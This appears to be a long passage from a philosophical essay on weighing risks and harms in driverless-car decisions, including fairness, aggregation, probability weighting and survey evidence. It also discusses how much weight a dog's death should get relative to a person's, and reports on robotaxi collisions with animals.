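The ex ante view is open to objection when some people's prospects are much worse than others'. Suppose we can save either Ted, who will otherwise certainly die, or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying, so Ted has by far the strongest complaint, and on the ex ante view we should save him, even though 800 people then die instead of one. Francis considers this objection decisive, and I see no good way for a defender of the pure view to avoid it.

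Frick accepts that his view is not sufficient on its own. In one of his cases, a miner called Jones will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones. But if there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick agrees that at some number like that we should let Jones die. He says that we must then also consider people's well-being in general.

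Francis doubts that this rescues the view. If reasons of well-being can explain why we should save the 800 New Yorkers, without also implying that enough headaches outweigh a death, then those reasons seem to be enough without considering individual prospects. Rüger adds that defenders of the ex post view could appeal to the same reasons and choose Vaccine 2 on the grounds that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss.

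Rüger's own objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the last box, he kills the hostage inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass stops the bullets, but the splinters disfigure the hostages slightly, which lowers each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. When you can see that Zeta is in the last box, the ex ante view tells you to spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's prospects are:

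- if he shoots at the 25 boxes: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) = 9.52
- if he shoots at the last box: (1/26 × 0) + (25/26 × 10) = 9.62

The ex ante view now implies that you should let him kill whoever is in the last box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference. A carmaker could exploit the same loophole by removing the sensors that detect who is in danger.

The ex post view avoids this result, but Francis argues that it adds up risks in a way its defenders should reject. Imagine that 99 million people each hold one of 100 million lottery tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. There is a 99% chance that somebody will die, so the ex post view tells us to stop the lottery. If Bill were the only person with a ticket, we could obviously let him run a one-in-100-million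 risk of death and prevent the broken fingers. People impose larger risks than that when they drive a friend with a broken finger to hospital. But Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries, and nobody else's is higher than his. The ex post view therefore seems to strengthen Bill's claim just because other people hold tickets.

Rüger has a good reply to this kind of argument. If a hundred million people each get a headache, nobody suffers more than a headache, but if each runs a tiny risk of death, one of them may die and suffer that whole harm. Someone can therefore refuse to add up headaches and still add up risks of death.

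Others have proposed views between the two. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. Zeta's complaint would then keep its full strength behind opaque glass, because she is already in the last box. Rüger, however, doubts that objective probabilities exist. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they have to live with. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, rejects using one model of risk for every case and would use the ex ante model where people's claims don't conflict. Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends some priority for known victims on the grounds that only actual people can have reasons to object.

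### Fairness and imposed risks

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose a car must kill either Ann or Ben. If their deaths have equal weights, tossing a coin has the same average harm as always hitting Ann, so the formula rates the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both of them a chance of surviving.

The objection matters more in practice when the two risks are almost equal. If Ann would have a 50% chance of dying if hit and Ben a 51% chance, following the formula always means hitting Ann. Tossing a coin would raise the average risk of death to 50.5%, which is one extra death in every 200 crashes. Someone who cares about fairness might accept that increase, although presumably not if Ben's risk were 90%.

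John Broome replies by treating unfairness as a harm in its own right. Ann's death is then worse if she never had a chance than if she lost a fair toss, and we can go on multiplying and adding as before. But we then need a number for unfairness, and how bad a death is depends on what might have happened instead. A second reply is that the argument for tossing a coin would also have us toss again after Ann loses, since we again face a choice between killing her and giving her a chance. Mark Machina answered in 1989 that she has already had her chance, so fairness doesn't require another.

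In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson objects that expected harm leaves out who imposes a risk, who benefits from it and whether the person in danger agreed. He thinks that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive, but he doesn't think a large benefit to other people is enough to override it. He proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger a pedestrian, for example, but she also relies on ambulances and deliveries, and perhaps drives herself.

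Hansson's condition arguably still needs numerical weights, because deciding whether a system works to someone's advantage requires weighing risks against benefits. But Hansson compares the pedestrian's risks with her own benefits, whereas the formula would let benefits to strangers outweigh her risks. In this respect, his condition is close to Frick's argument about Ann and the vaccine.

### One death, five million headaches and five million small risks

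Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), used small risks to argue that enough headaches can be worse than a death. As Beckers and colleagues retell it, he compares three events:

- one person dies prematurely
- five million people have a moderate headache
- five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying

Most people think one death is worse than any number of headaches. They also seem to think that many headaches are worse than the same number of one-in-a-million risks of death, since they would readily drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller even if the trip carried that risk. But if poisonous gas exposed five million people in a city to the same risk, they would think this worse than a single death. About five people would be expected to die, and the chance that nobody would is only 0.7%. These judgements form a circle, so at least one must be rejected. Norcross rejects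 the claim that a death is worse than any number of headaches.

The two contractualist views reject other claims in the circle. On the ex ante view, five million tiny risks are not worse than one certain death, because nobody has a strong complaint about them. On the ex post view, the headaches are not worse than the risks, because the risks will almost certainly kill someone. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, also argues that we can't consistently refuse to sacrifice a life to cure headaches while accepting a tiny risk of death each time we cure one, because someone will probably die if we keep taking the risk.

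Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a circle. They argue that people know driving from experience and treat its danger as roughly zero, but exaggerate the danger of the gas because it is new and frightening. The five million risks therefore feel like two different events, with the driving less bad than the headaches and the gas worse than a death.

This plausibly explains the judgements, but it doesn't justify them. The drives and the gas each kill about five people. If the risk of driving counted as zero, five million fatal risks on the road would matter less than one bruise. Fear can justify some of the difference, because being afraid is unpleasant, but a scheme can count fear as a separate harm without treating the gas as deadlier than the drives.

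A better justification is that the drivers choose a risk to cure their own headaches, while somebody else imposes the gas on the city's residents, who gain nothing. This difference would remain if the drivers were terrified and the residents calm, so it doesn't depend on anyone misjudging probabilities. It also supports Hansson's view that the size of a risk is only part of what matters.

### When probabilities feel larger or smaller than they are

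Beckers and colleagues use the same idea, called probability weighting, to explain how fast people want driverless cars to go. They suppose that a trip at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash and that driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. They assign a utility of 1 to a quick, safe trip, 0.9 to a slower safe trip and −1,000,000 to a fatal crash. The results are roughly as follows.

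| | At the speed limit | At 80% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Expected utility | 0 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm, with a quick, safe trip as the default | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm if people treat the risk as zero | 0 | 0.1 |

Slower driving is better on both ordinary measures, but Beckers and colleagues say most people prefer a car that drives at the speed limit, even when they know the figures. Treating the risk of injury as zero reproduces that preference.

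Another possible explanation is that many people who want to drive at the limit are in a hurry. The result depends on treating a death as ten million times as bad as a slower trip. If a fatal crash had a utility above about −200,000, full speed would be better even with undistorted probabilities. At the official US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, avoiding a one-in-two-million risk of death is worth $7.10. Driving at 80% of the speed adds seven and a half minutes to a half-hour trip, so slowing down is worthwhile only for people who value their time at less than about $57 an hour.

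A manufacturer has even less reason to treat the risk as zero. On the supposed figures, there would be 1,000 fatal crashes across a billion trips at the speed limit and 500 at the lower speed. The time saved may or may not justify the extra 500 crashes, but we can't weigh one against the other if we round each risk down to zero.

Heidari and colleagues study the opposite distortion, in which small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. They use a standard curve from the economist Drazen Prelec, which in its simplest form replaces a probability *p* with

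w(*p*) = e^(−(−ln *p*)^α)

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α means more distortion. They then ask how a society that perceives risks in this way would want to share out one unit of harm. The table shows the totals when α is 0.65.

| Who bears the risk | True expected harm | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Two people, 50% each | 1 | 0.91 |
| Three people, one third each | 1 | 1.04 |
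| 100 people, 1% each | 1 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 people, 0.1% each | 1 | 30 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that, with this curve, a coin toss between two people always has the lowest perceived harm. They think this may help explain policies that concentrate a risk on a few people without making anyone a certain victim. The US military draft, for instance, once left men uncertain from the age of 18 to 26 about whether they would be called up. A later system called up 20-year-olds first, and men became less likely to be called up with each year past that age.

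The model fits the draft better than it fits the comparison between one certain death and 1,000 small risks. It predicts that people will find the small risks 30 times as bad, but people moved by the identifiable victim effect find the certain death worse. Some other consideration, such as fairness, must explain their reaction. Beckers and colleagues also quote Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's observation that people either neglect very unlikely events or overweight them. A theory that allows both can fit almost any judgement after the fact, unless it specifies in advance which to expect. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people underweight risks they know from experience and overweight those they only read about, which can at least be tested.

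Heidari and colleagues say they are describing preferences, not recommending policies. They note that experts disagree about whether governments should spend money to reassure people about imaginary risks.

### Limited aggregation when a death is only possible

Under limited aggregation, no number of headaches outweighs a death. This view becomes harder to apply when the death is uncertain. Lazar asks whether we should prevent many headaches or save one person from a 50% chance of dying. He then lowers the chance to one in 10,000 and observes that at some point we must prevent the headaches.

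If we discount a person's claim by the probability of harm before asking whether headaches are relevant to it, a one-in-a-million risk of death becomes a very weak claim, and headaches count against it. This gives sensible answers in single cases, but after five million such cases about five people will have died to prevent headaches. If we instead judge relevance by the full size of the possible harm, headaches never count against any risk of death. It would then be wrong to drive to the pharmacy to treat a headache, because driving carries a small risk of killing someone.

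In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Horton uses an argument about risk to conclude that no version of limited aggregation is adequate. The argument relies on principles about series of choices. Wu doubts these principles, partly because they conflict with common intuitions about options that are on a par. Lazar also thinks limited aggregation can survive, and develops several ways to extend it to risk.

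The reply about series of choices may work for a person who makes each decision separately. It helps a carmaker less, because the carmaker can foresee all five million cases when it writes the rule. The headaches count if the carmaker judges each trip on its own, but not if it judges the rule as a whole, because the deaths are then almost certain.

Small chances of large disasters cause a related problem. Francis imagines that 100 Texans will certainly die unless we help them, while eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of all dying together. Helping the New Yorkers saves 800 lives on average. The usual ex ante and ex post versions of limited aggregation both imply that we should help the Texans, because each New Yorker's risk is tiny and probably nobody in New York will die. Francis argues that even a small risk of death must be relevant when weighed against a certain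 death, and that we should protect the New Yorkers, as the formula also implies.

### What people choose when the harm is uncertain

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether risk affects people's choices in four online experiments with participants from the United States. Each participant programmed a car that would meet five pedestrians in a tunnel. It could hit the wall, endangering the participant as its driver, or drive on and endanger the pedestrians. The danger was a stated chance of serious injury, including death. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in choices that a factor explains once one sets the other factors aside.

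| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | Risk to both sides, always equal | 0.047 |
| 2 | 276 | Risk to the driver | 0.333 |
| | | Risk to the pedestrians | 0.275 |
| | | Interaction of the two risks | 0.076 |
| 3 | 111 | Risk to the driver, with participants setting a threshold | 0.077 |
| 4 | 200 | Risk to the pedestrians | 0.056 |
| | | Choices of other drivers | 0.059 |

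In the second experiment, people chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was lower and when the pedestrians' risk was higher. Both effects were large, and a harm-weighting scheme would predict both.

Fixed weights fit the first experiment less well. When both sides face the same risk *p*, hitting the wall scores *p* times the driver's weight and driving on scores 5*p*. The probability cancels out, so someone with fixed weights should make the same choice at 10% as at 90%. But people became less willing to hit the wall as the shared risk rose. The effect was small, but it suggests that people protect themselves more when the danger is greater, which a fixed weight for oneself can't reproduce.

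In the third experiment, participants said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should hit the wall. With equal weights, the answer should be a fifth of the driver's risk, or 18% when the driver's risk is 90%. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. Because de Melo and colleagues counted "always hit the wall" as a threshold of 0 and "always drive on" as 100, the average may not match any participant's actual rule.

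The fourth experiment kept the driver's risk at 90% and told participants what other people had supposedly chosen. Those who were told that most others hit the wall were more likely to do so themselves. If harm weights depend on what people believe others chose, a manufacturer that fits them to people's answers may get different weights from different groups.

Krügel and Uhl studied ordinary traffic, where a collision is unlikely but the car's position affects who is most at risk. In December 2021 they surveyed 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, sex and federal state. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and used a 99-step slider to place a self-driving car between two other road users. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

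Participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a crash in exchange for fewer deaths if one happened. When the self-driving car was empty, each one-point rise in the ratio of passengers shifted it by 2.17 steps on average, so going from equal numbers to five against one moved it by about nine steps. When participants imagined themselves inside, it shifted by 1.62 steps per point, but the difference was not statistically significant. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but this result was only marginal (*p* = 0.088).

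The participants who imagined riding in the car therefore accepted extra risk to protect strangers. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92% correctly said that the middle position was safest for the car, which suggests that they had not misunderstood the risk. But nobody was in real danger, and Krügel and Uhl recommend repeating the study with money at stake.

Krügel and Uhl, like Goodall, suggest training driving software on judgements that people make in advance. The software would still copy errors that people make even when they are calm, such as exaggerating small probabilities.

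### The 5% risk to the person

Judging ex ante rather than ex post makes little difference in a single encounter with the dog, because only one person is in danger and that person will probably be unhurt. The choice matters more when a manufacturer writes a rule for its whole fleet. Suppose the thousand cases described earlier, in which swerving injures about fifty people and spares about a thousand dogs, happen in a country of 100 million people.

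If everyone in the country owned one dog and faced the same risks, the swerving rule would give each person a one-in-two-million chance of injury and remove a one-in-100,000 chance of losing their dog. Many owners would probably accept that, and Frick's argument about Ann would support the rule even though the rule is certain to injure people. But most countries also have people who neither own nor want a dog. They would bear the same risk of injury and get nothing in return, so by Hansson's standard the rule would need another justification, such as the interests of the dogs.

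Probability weighting could also reverse the decision. With α at 0.65, a 5% risk feels like 13%. If a serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, the dog's weight would have to exceed about 0.0137, instead of 0.00525, to justify swerving. A driver who gave the dog a weight of 0.01 would spare it if she used the 5% and kill it if she used the 13%. Over a thousand cases, software that used the 13% would act as though swerving would injure 130 people, when its designers know that the number is about 50.

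## Whether animals such as dogs should be weighed, and by how much

The dog's harm weight has so far been an assumption, and defending it requires answering three separate questions. Does the dog have moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake? If so, does a given amount of harm to the dog count as much as the same amount of harm to a person? And how much does a dog lose by dying? A vet might hold that a dog's pain matters as much as a person's, but that a dog loses far less by dying because it has fewer years left and no plans for the future.

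For a dog with moral status, the weight is a product:

*d* = status factor × relative loss

The status factor is how much a unit of harm to the dog counts if the same unit of harm to a person counts as 1. The relative loss is what the dog loses by dying, divided by what a person loses. Someone who sets *d* at 0.05 might think that dogs matter as much as people but lose a twentieth as much by dying, or that they matter a tenth as much and lose half as much.

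### Whether a dog counts for its own sake

Kant thought we have no duties to dogs, only duties to people that involve dogs. In his lectures on ethics, he discussed a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer earn its keep. According to Kant, the man does not wrong the dog, but he damages the kindness he owes to other people. A car designed on this view would count a dog's death only for its effects on people, such as the owner's grief.

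It is hard to explain why cruelty to dogs would make anyone callous towards people unless a dog's suffering is bad in much the same way as a person's. Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1789 that we ask whether animals can suffer, and hardly anyone now doubts that dogs can. Some Kantians agree that animals count. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that animals are ends in themselves, because things can go well or badly for them from their own point of view.

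### Equal interests, the lifeboat and graded status

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) defends equal consideration of interests, the principle that equal interests count equally whatever the species. A slap that makes a baby scream may barely bother a horse, but some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurt the baby, and Singer thinks the two pains would then be equally bad. On this view the status factor is 1. That doesn't make killing a dog as bad as killing a person. Most people have hopes and plans that death would cut off, so the dog's loss may be small by comparison.

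The most serious objection is that the point about plans applies within our own species too. A newborn baby has no plans, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities may have no more than a dog. Singer accepts that their deaths, leaving aside the effect on their families, may be no worse than the death of an animal with a similar mental life. Many people would sooner give up equal consideration than accept this. Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* offers them a reason to do so by defending loyalty to one's own species. Such loyalty has limits, though, since even parents who may feed their own children first may not run over another child to spare their own a bruise.

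Tom Regan reached a similar ranking of deaths from a theory of rights. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that all creatures with desires, memories and a welfare of their own, including dogs, have equal inherent value. He then imagined four ordinary adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Unless one of them goes overboard, all five will drown. Regan would throw out the dog, because any of the humans would lose more opportunities for satisfaction by dying than the dog would. He added that a million dogs should go overboard if that were the only way to save the four people. He compares losses one individual at a time and does not add the dogs' losses together.

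Singer asked how Regan could accept drowning a million dogs to save four people in a lifeboat, yet forbid a lethal experiment on one dog that would save many people. Regan replied that everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger, whereas the experimenter endangers an animal that was safe. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what we can infer about the car from the lifeboat. If the dog is already in the road and swerving would endanger someone on the sidewalk, the person is the one who was safe. Regan's comparison of individual losses also gives no general priority to humans. A dog loses more by dying than a person loses through a bruise, so Regan would presumably not kill a dog to prevent a bruise.

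Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) rejects equal consideration. Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities, so the same amount of pain counts for less in a dog than in a person. If a dog loses an eighth as much as a person by dying, and its losses count for a tenth as much because of its lower moral status, its weight is 0.0125 relative to a person's. The dog's simpler mind may then lower its weight twice, because it has less to lose and because its losses count for less.

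A bigger problem is that people's capacities also differ, so a graded scale seems to put some human beings below others. Kagan answers partly that what someone could have been matters, and partly that rules for real people have to use a few broad levels, with ordinary humans together on one of them. This preserves equality among most humans, but makes that equality look like a matter of convenience.

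### Humans first, without exception

Lexical priority for humans needs no status factor, because no number of dogs can outweigh any harm to a person. Like a strict reading of the German ethics commission's rule, it would require the car to kill the dog to spare its passenger a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise. If a bruise counts as a minor injury, at 0.003 of a death, a numerical weight *d* would give the same result only if it were below 0.000001 × 0.003, or three billionths. At that weight, 300 million dogs would count for less than one person. Few people live by such a rule. Owners drive sick dogs to the vet, even though every trip carries some risk of hitting a pedestrian.

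Giving people strict priority over dogs would leave dogs out of almost every decision, because dogs would matter only when two manoeuvres posed exactly the same risk to people, and the risks nearly always differ slightly. A designer who adopted this rule to give dogs a little weight and people much more would get software that almost always behaved as though dogs had no weight.

A defender of giving people absolute priority over dogs could apply that priority only above some level of risk, such as a one-in-100,000 chance of serious injury. But then a tiny increase in risk past that level would switch the car from sparing one dog to killing any number of them. The ignored risks would also add up. Over ten million encounters just below that level, a fleet of these cars would seriously injure about 100 people to save dogs.

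It seems more promising to say that dogs' deaths can outweigh a person's lesser injuries but never a person's death. This fits the judgements that a person in a lifeboat should be saved over any number of dogs, and that a dog's death is worse than a person's bruise. It also resembles the limited aggregation that many people accept when they deny that any number of headaches can outweigh a death, and it has the same difficulty with risk. If a 5% chance of killing someone counts as a death, no number of dogs saved can justify taking that chance. If it counts as something smaller, saving enough dogs can justify it, and when the choice is repeated enough times, people will be killed to save dogs.

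### Estimating what an animal can feel

Anyone who gives dogs a numerical weight needs to estimate how much dogs have to lose. The most developed comparison of species comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, relative to a human's. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the work and later edited a book about it, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024).

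The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It also assumes, as Singer does, that equal amounts of welfare count equally. The graded alternative is that the same amount of welfare counts more in some beings than in others, which Rethink Priorities considers very hard to defend.

Nobody can directly measure how intensely a pig suffers, so the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings may represent what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare options on a single scale, or help it learn. Under any of these theories, animals with richer concepts, more complex decisions and more varied emotions might also have a wider range of feeling. The researchers searched the scientific literature for over 100 traits that might indicate such differences, including reversal learning, the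 ability to suppress a response to a reward and switch to another behaviour.

They combined the traits in several models and ran simulations to get a spread of estimates for each species. They then adjusted the results for the chance that some animals experience more moments per second than we do, and for the probability that each species is sentient. The table gives some of the results, with the human range set to 1.

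| Species | Median | Low estimate (5th percentile) | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |

Rethink Priorities' project covered farmed animals, so it has no estimate for dogs. A weight of 0.5 for a dog is therefore a guess based on the estimates for pigs, the highest of which is about 200 times the lowest. Rethink Priorities calls all its estimates placeholders.

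Critics doubt that the traits have much to do with feeling. An animal that learns quickly might not suffer more from a broken leg than one that learns slowly. Rethink Priorities also doubts some of the traits but kept them, because there is no independent measure of animals' feelings to test them against. The scoring is also coarse. The researchers marked a trait such as parental care as present or absent, although it takes very different forms in chickens and humans.

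Another objection is that the literature contains few negative results, even for abilities that many animals probably lack, so the estimates may be too high. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and doesn't know how large a correction it requires. Its researchers did treat missing evidence about a trait as a reason to lower the estimate, which works in the opposite direction. They also find it implausible that bees have wider welfare ranges than salmon, but they kept the result because they saw no principled way to change it.

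Dropping hedonism would matter less than one might expect, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. Friendship or achievement may still be good for people in ways that have no equivalent for pigs. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* concludes that a different theory would probably change the estimated gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. It more specifically estimates that the animals' welfare ranges would shrink by about two thirds.

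A different indicator can change the answer more. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017), Débora Jardim-Messeder, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 530 million neurons in a dog's cerebral cortex. A human has about 16 billion, so if ranges were proportional to cortical neurons, a dog's would be about one thirtieth of a human's. Rethink Priorities rejects neuron counts as the only measure. Nobody has shown that twice as many neurons make a pain twice as bad, but nobody has shown a similar link between reversal learning and the badness of pain either.

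### What owners will pay

Economists study what people will give up for their dogs, which avoids the question of what dogs feel. In *Monetizing Bowser*, Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2019) estimated the value of a statistical dog life with the method used to estimate such values for people. In May 2018 they asked 4,682 Americans who kept a dog mainly as a pet to imagine a new strain of canine flu with a 12% chance of killing their dog during the coming year. A vaccine would cut the risk to 2%, and each owner said whether they would buy it at a price chosen at random between $5 and $3,000.

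People are often generous with imaginary money, so the researchers counted a yes only if the owner was at least 8 out of 10 certain. The average owner would pay $676 to cut the risk by ten percentage points:

$676 ÷ 0.10 = $6,760

Carlson and colleagues nevertheless recommend a value of $10,000, because they think their direct estimate is too low. Counting every yes answer would almost double that estimate. Answers from owners who found both the flu and the vaccine believable also implied a value more than twice as high as other owners' answers did.

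Another group of owners considered a weaker vaccine that cut the risk only to 6%. They would pay $603 on average, which implies $10,050 for a dog's life. The researchers take the lower payment as a sign that people understood the question. But this vaccine removes six tenths as much risk as the stronger one, so owners would pay only about $406 if they paid in proportion to the risk removed. They seem to pay partly for having protected the dog at all, so the estimated value of a dog's life depends on the size of the risk reduction in the survey.

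Carlson and colleagues also warn that their figure doesn't necessarily show what people would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular animal. They give the example of a family that spends a limited amount on making the house safer for a grandmother, but would spend everything it had to keep her alive after a fall. The dog in front of the car is like the grandmother after the fall. In another survey they cite, 10 of 190 respondents claimed they would pay more than $100,000 for surgery to save a pet dog.

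### The 5% risk, worked both ways

The current US transport figure for a person is $14.2 million. Dividing $10,000 by this gives the dog a weight of about 0.0007. Carlson and colleagues use $10 million for a person, which would give the dog a weight of 0.001 and lead to the same decisions.

The other method multiplies the dog's welfare range by the years it loses. If a dog has a range of 0.5 and would have lived another 10 years, and a person would have lived another 40, the weight is:

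0.5 × 10/40 = 0.125

The table applies the official US injury fractions to these weights and to some variants. In each case, the person faces a 5% risk of injury and the dog will otherwise certainly die.

| Basis for the weight | The dog's weight | Worst injury to the person at which the car still spares the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' payments | 0.0007 | Minor |
| Low estimate for pigs, 0.005 × 10/40 | 0.00125 | Minor |
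| Cortical neurons, 1/30 × 10/40 | 0.008 | Serious |
| Range of 0.5, cut by two thirds | 0.04 | Critical |
| Range of 0.5 | 0.125 | Death |

If the dog's weight is 0.0007, the car should swerve to spare it only if the risk of a serious injury is below about 0.7%. If the weight is 0.125, the car should spare the dog even if swerving has a 12% chance of killing the person.

The two main weights for a dog differ by a factor of about 180, and lifespan explains none of the difference because both weights compare single years of life. If a dog's 10 remaining years are worth $10,000, each year is worth $1,000. The same calculation for a person gave $355,000 a year. Based on what owners pay, a year of a dog's life is therefore worth about 1/355 of a year of a person's, compared with half based on a welfare range of 0.5.

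The figure for a person reflects what people pay to protect themselves, while the figure for a dog reflects what its owner pays to protect it, out of a budget that also has to cover rent and food. The dog's own interest in staying alive counts only as far as its owner cares about it, and a stray dog that nobody cares about would get a weight of zero. Carlson and colleagues expect this objection and reply that children don't buy their own safety either. But most people would reject a low value for a child whose parents didn't care about her, and would say the parents were mistaken. If the dog has moral status, one can say the same about an indifferent owner.

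The choice of method depends mainly on whether the dog counts for its own sake. If Kant was right that it doesn't, owners' payments measure most of what is at stake, but otherwise they leave out the main victim, the dog. The welfare-range method leaves out the owner's grief, but including it would raise the weight only from 0.125 to about 0.1257.

The higher weight makes eight dogs count as much as one person. If a fleet following the car's rule faced this choice a thousand times, and the 5% risk was always a risk of death, it would kill about 50 people to save about 1,000 dogs. Many readers will take this as proof that the weight is wrong. Rethink Priorities answers that intuitions about what animals can feel are unreliable, especially when they come from disliking the practical consequences, and that another assumption may be the one that is wrong.

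One assumption that could be questioned is that the best and worst experiences are equally far from neutral. Suppose a person's welfare runs from −50 to 50, and a dog's from −40 to 10 instead of from −25 to 25. The dog's range is still half the person's, but a year at its best is worth only 10/50, or a fifth, of a person's best year. The weight falls to 0.05, which makes a 5% risk of a person's death exactly as bad as the dog's death. Another assumption is that the number of years lost measures how bad a death is. Jeff McMahan argued in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that death is worse for someone with strong psychological ties to their own future, such as plans and expectations. A dog's ties are probably weaker than a person's, which would lower the weight further.

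This evidence does not justify programming a car with a weight of 0.125. It supports 0.0007 no better as a measure of what the dog itself loses, because even the low estimate for pigs leads to a weight nearly twice as high. Reaching 0.0007 also requires giving the dog a low status factor, which needs a moral argument.

### Other people's dogs and other people

People's choices in surveys imply different weights for a pet depending on whose it is and which person is at risk. Richard Topolski and colleagues, in *Choosing Between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal* (2013), asked 573 people whether they would save a pet or a person from a runaway bus. About 40% would save their own pet over a foreign tourist. Far fewer would save it over a sibling or close friend, and people were also less willing to save someone else's pet.

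Choosing a pet over a tourist implies a harm weight above 1 for the pet, although owners' payments implied a weight of less than a thousandth. These results need not contradict each other, because the payments compare what owners spend on their dogs with what people spend on their own safety, and few people would spend $14.2 million, or even $10,000, on a foreign tourist. But the survey does show that the weight depends as much on the relationship as on the animal. A car that followed its owner's preferences would protect the dog on the back seat but run over the same dog if it were in the road.

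In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola and colleagues compared adults with children aged 5 to 9. When nobody's own pet was involved, almost all the adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs. If a dog has a fixed weight relative to a person, this choice puts it below 0.01, which fits owners' payments but not a welfare range of 0.5. The choice would also fit lexical priority. The children often chose several dogs over one person, and many valued one dog as much as one person.

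Caviola and colleagues examined why people put humans ahead of animals in *Humans First* (2022), using six studies with 2,217 participants. Most participants put humans first even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Mental capacities had some effect on participants' priorities, but more for animals than for humans. Many participants also thought that members of any species should favour their own.

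Singer would call adults' preference for humans a prejudice that children haven't yet learned, while Williams would see it as a loyalty that adults are right to have acquired. The studies don't show who is right, but they are evidence against the idea that adults rank humans higher only because they think humans have more to lose. Even a perfectly accurate welfare range could therefore predict these judgements badly.

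### Robotaxis and animals

Companies that run driverless taxis have said little about how much weight their cars give to animals. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), David Margines, a product director at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says that around large animals its cars use avoidance manoeuvres, giving priority to reducing the danger to humans. A collision with a moose can kill the people in the car. For small animals such as chipmunks and birds, Margines says the software takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous.

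Both explanations concern human safety, so they are compatible with giving the chipmunk a small weight or none. They also don't cover dogs, which matter to their owners but are usually too small to endanger passengers. Singer told Berk that cars should minimise harm to humans and animals alike. He worries that programmers will favour pets over other animals, but he would accept this rather than have cars ignore animals altogether.

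Collisions with animals may reveal little about how much weight driverless cars give them. On 27 October 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Surveillance video obtained by Mission Local (2025) shows that KitKat was under the car for about 25 seconds while a woman crouched by the front tyre and tried to get him out. Within seconds of her stepping back, the car drove off over him. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under and known it was still there, whereas the car immediately lost track of it.

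Avoiding KitKat's death would have required no trade-off. The car was standing still and could have waited a little longer without endangering anyone, so any weight above zero for the cat would have kept the car there if the software had registered the cat's presence. The fault was in detecting the cat or keeping track of it.

About a month later, another Waymo taxi in the city, carrying a family, hit a small unleashed dog. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reports that city officials heard a vet had put the dog down but could not confirm it. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that the US road safety agency had recorded at least 14 collisions between Waymo taxis and animals since 2021. In Austin, a car from the company Avride ran over a mother duck near her nest in the spring of 2026. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore,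 2026) reports that a resident said the car never slowed down. Avride investigated and temporarily kept its cars off nearby roads.

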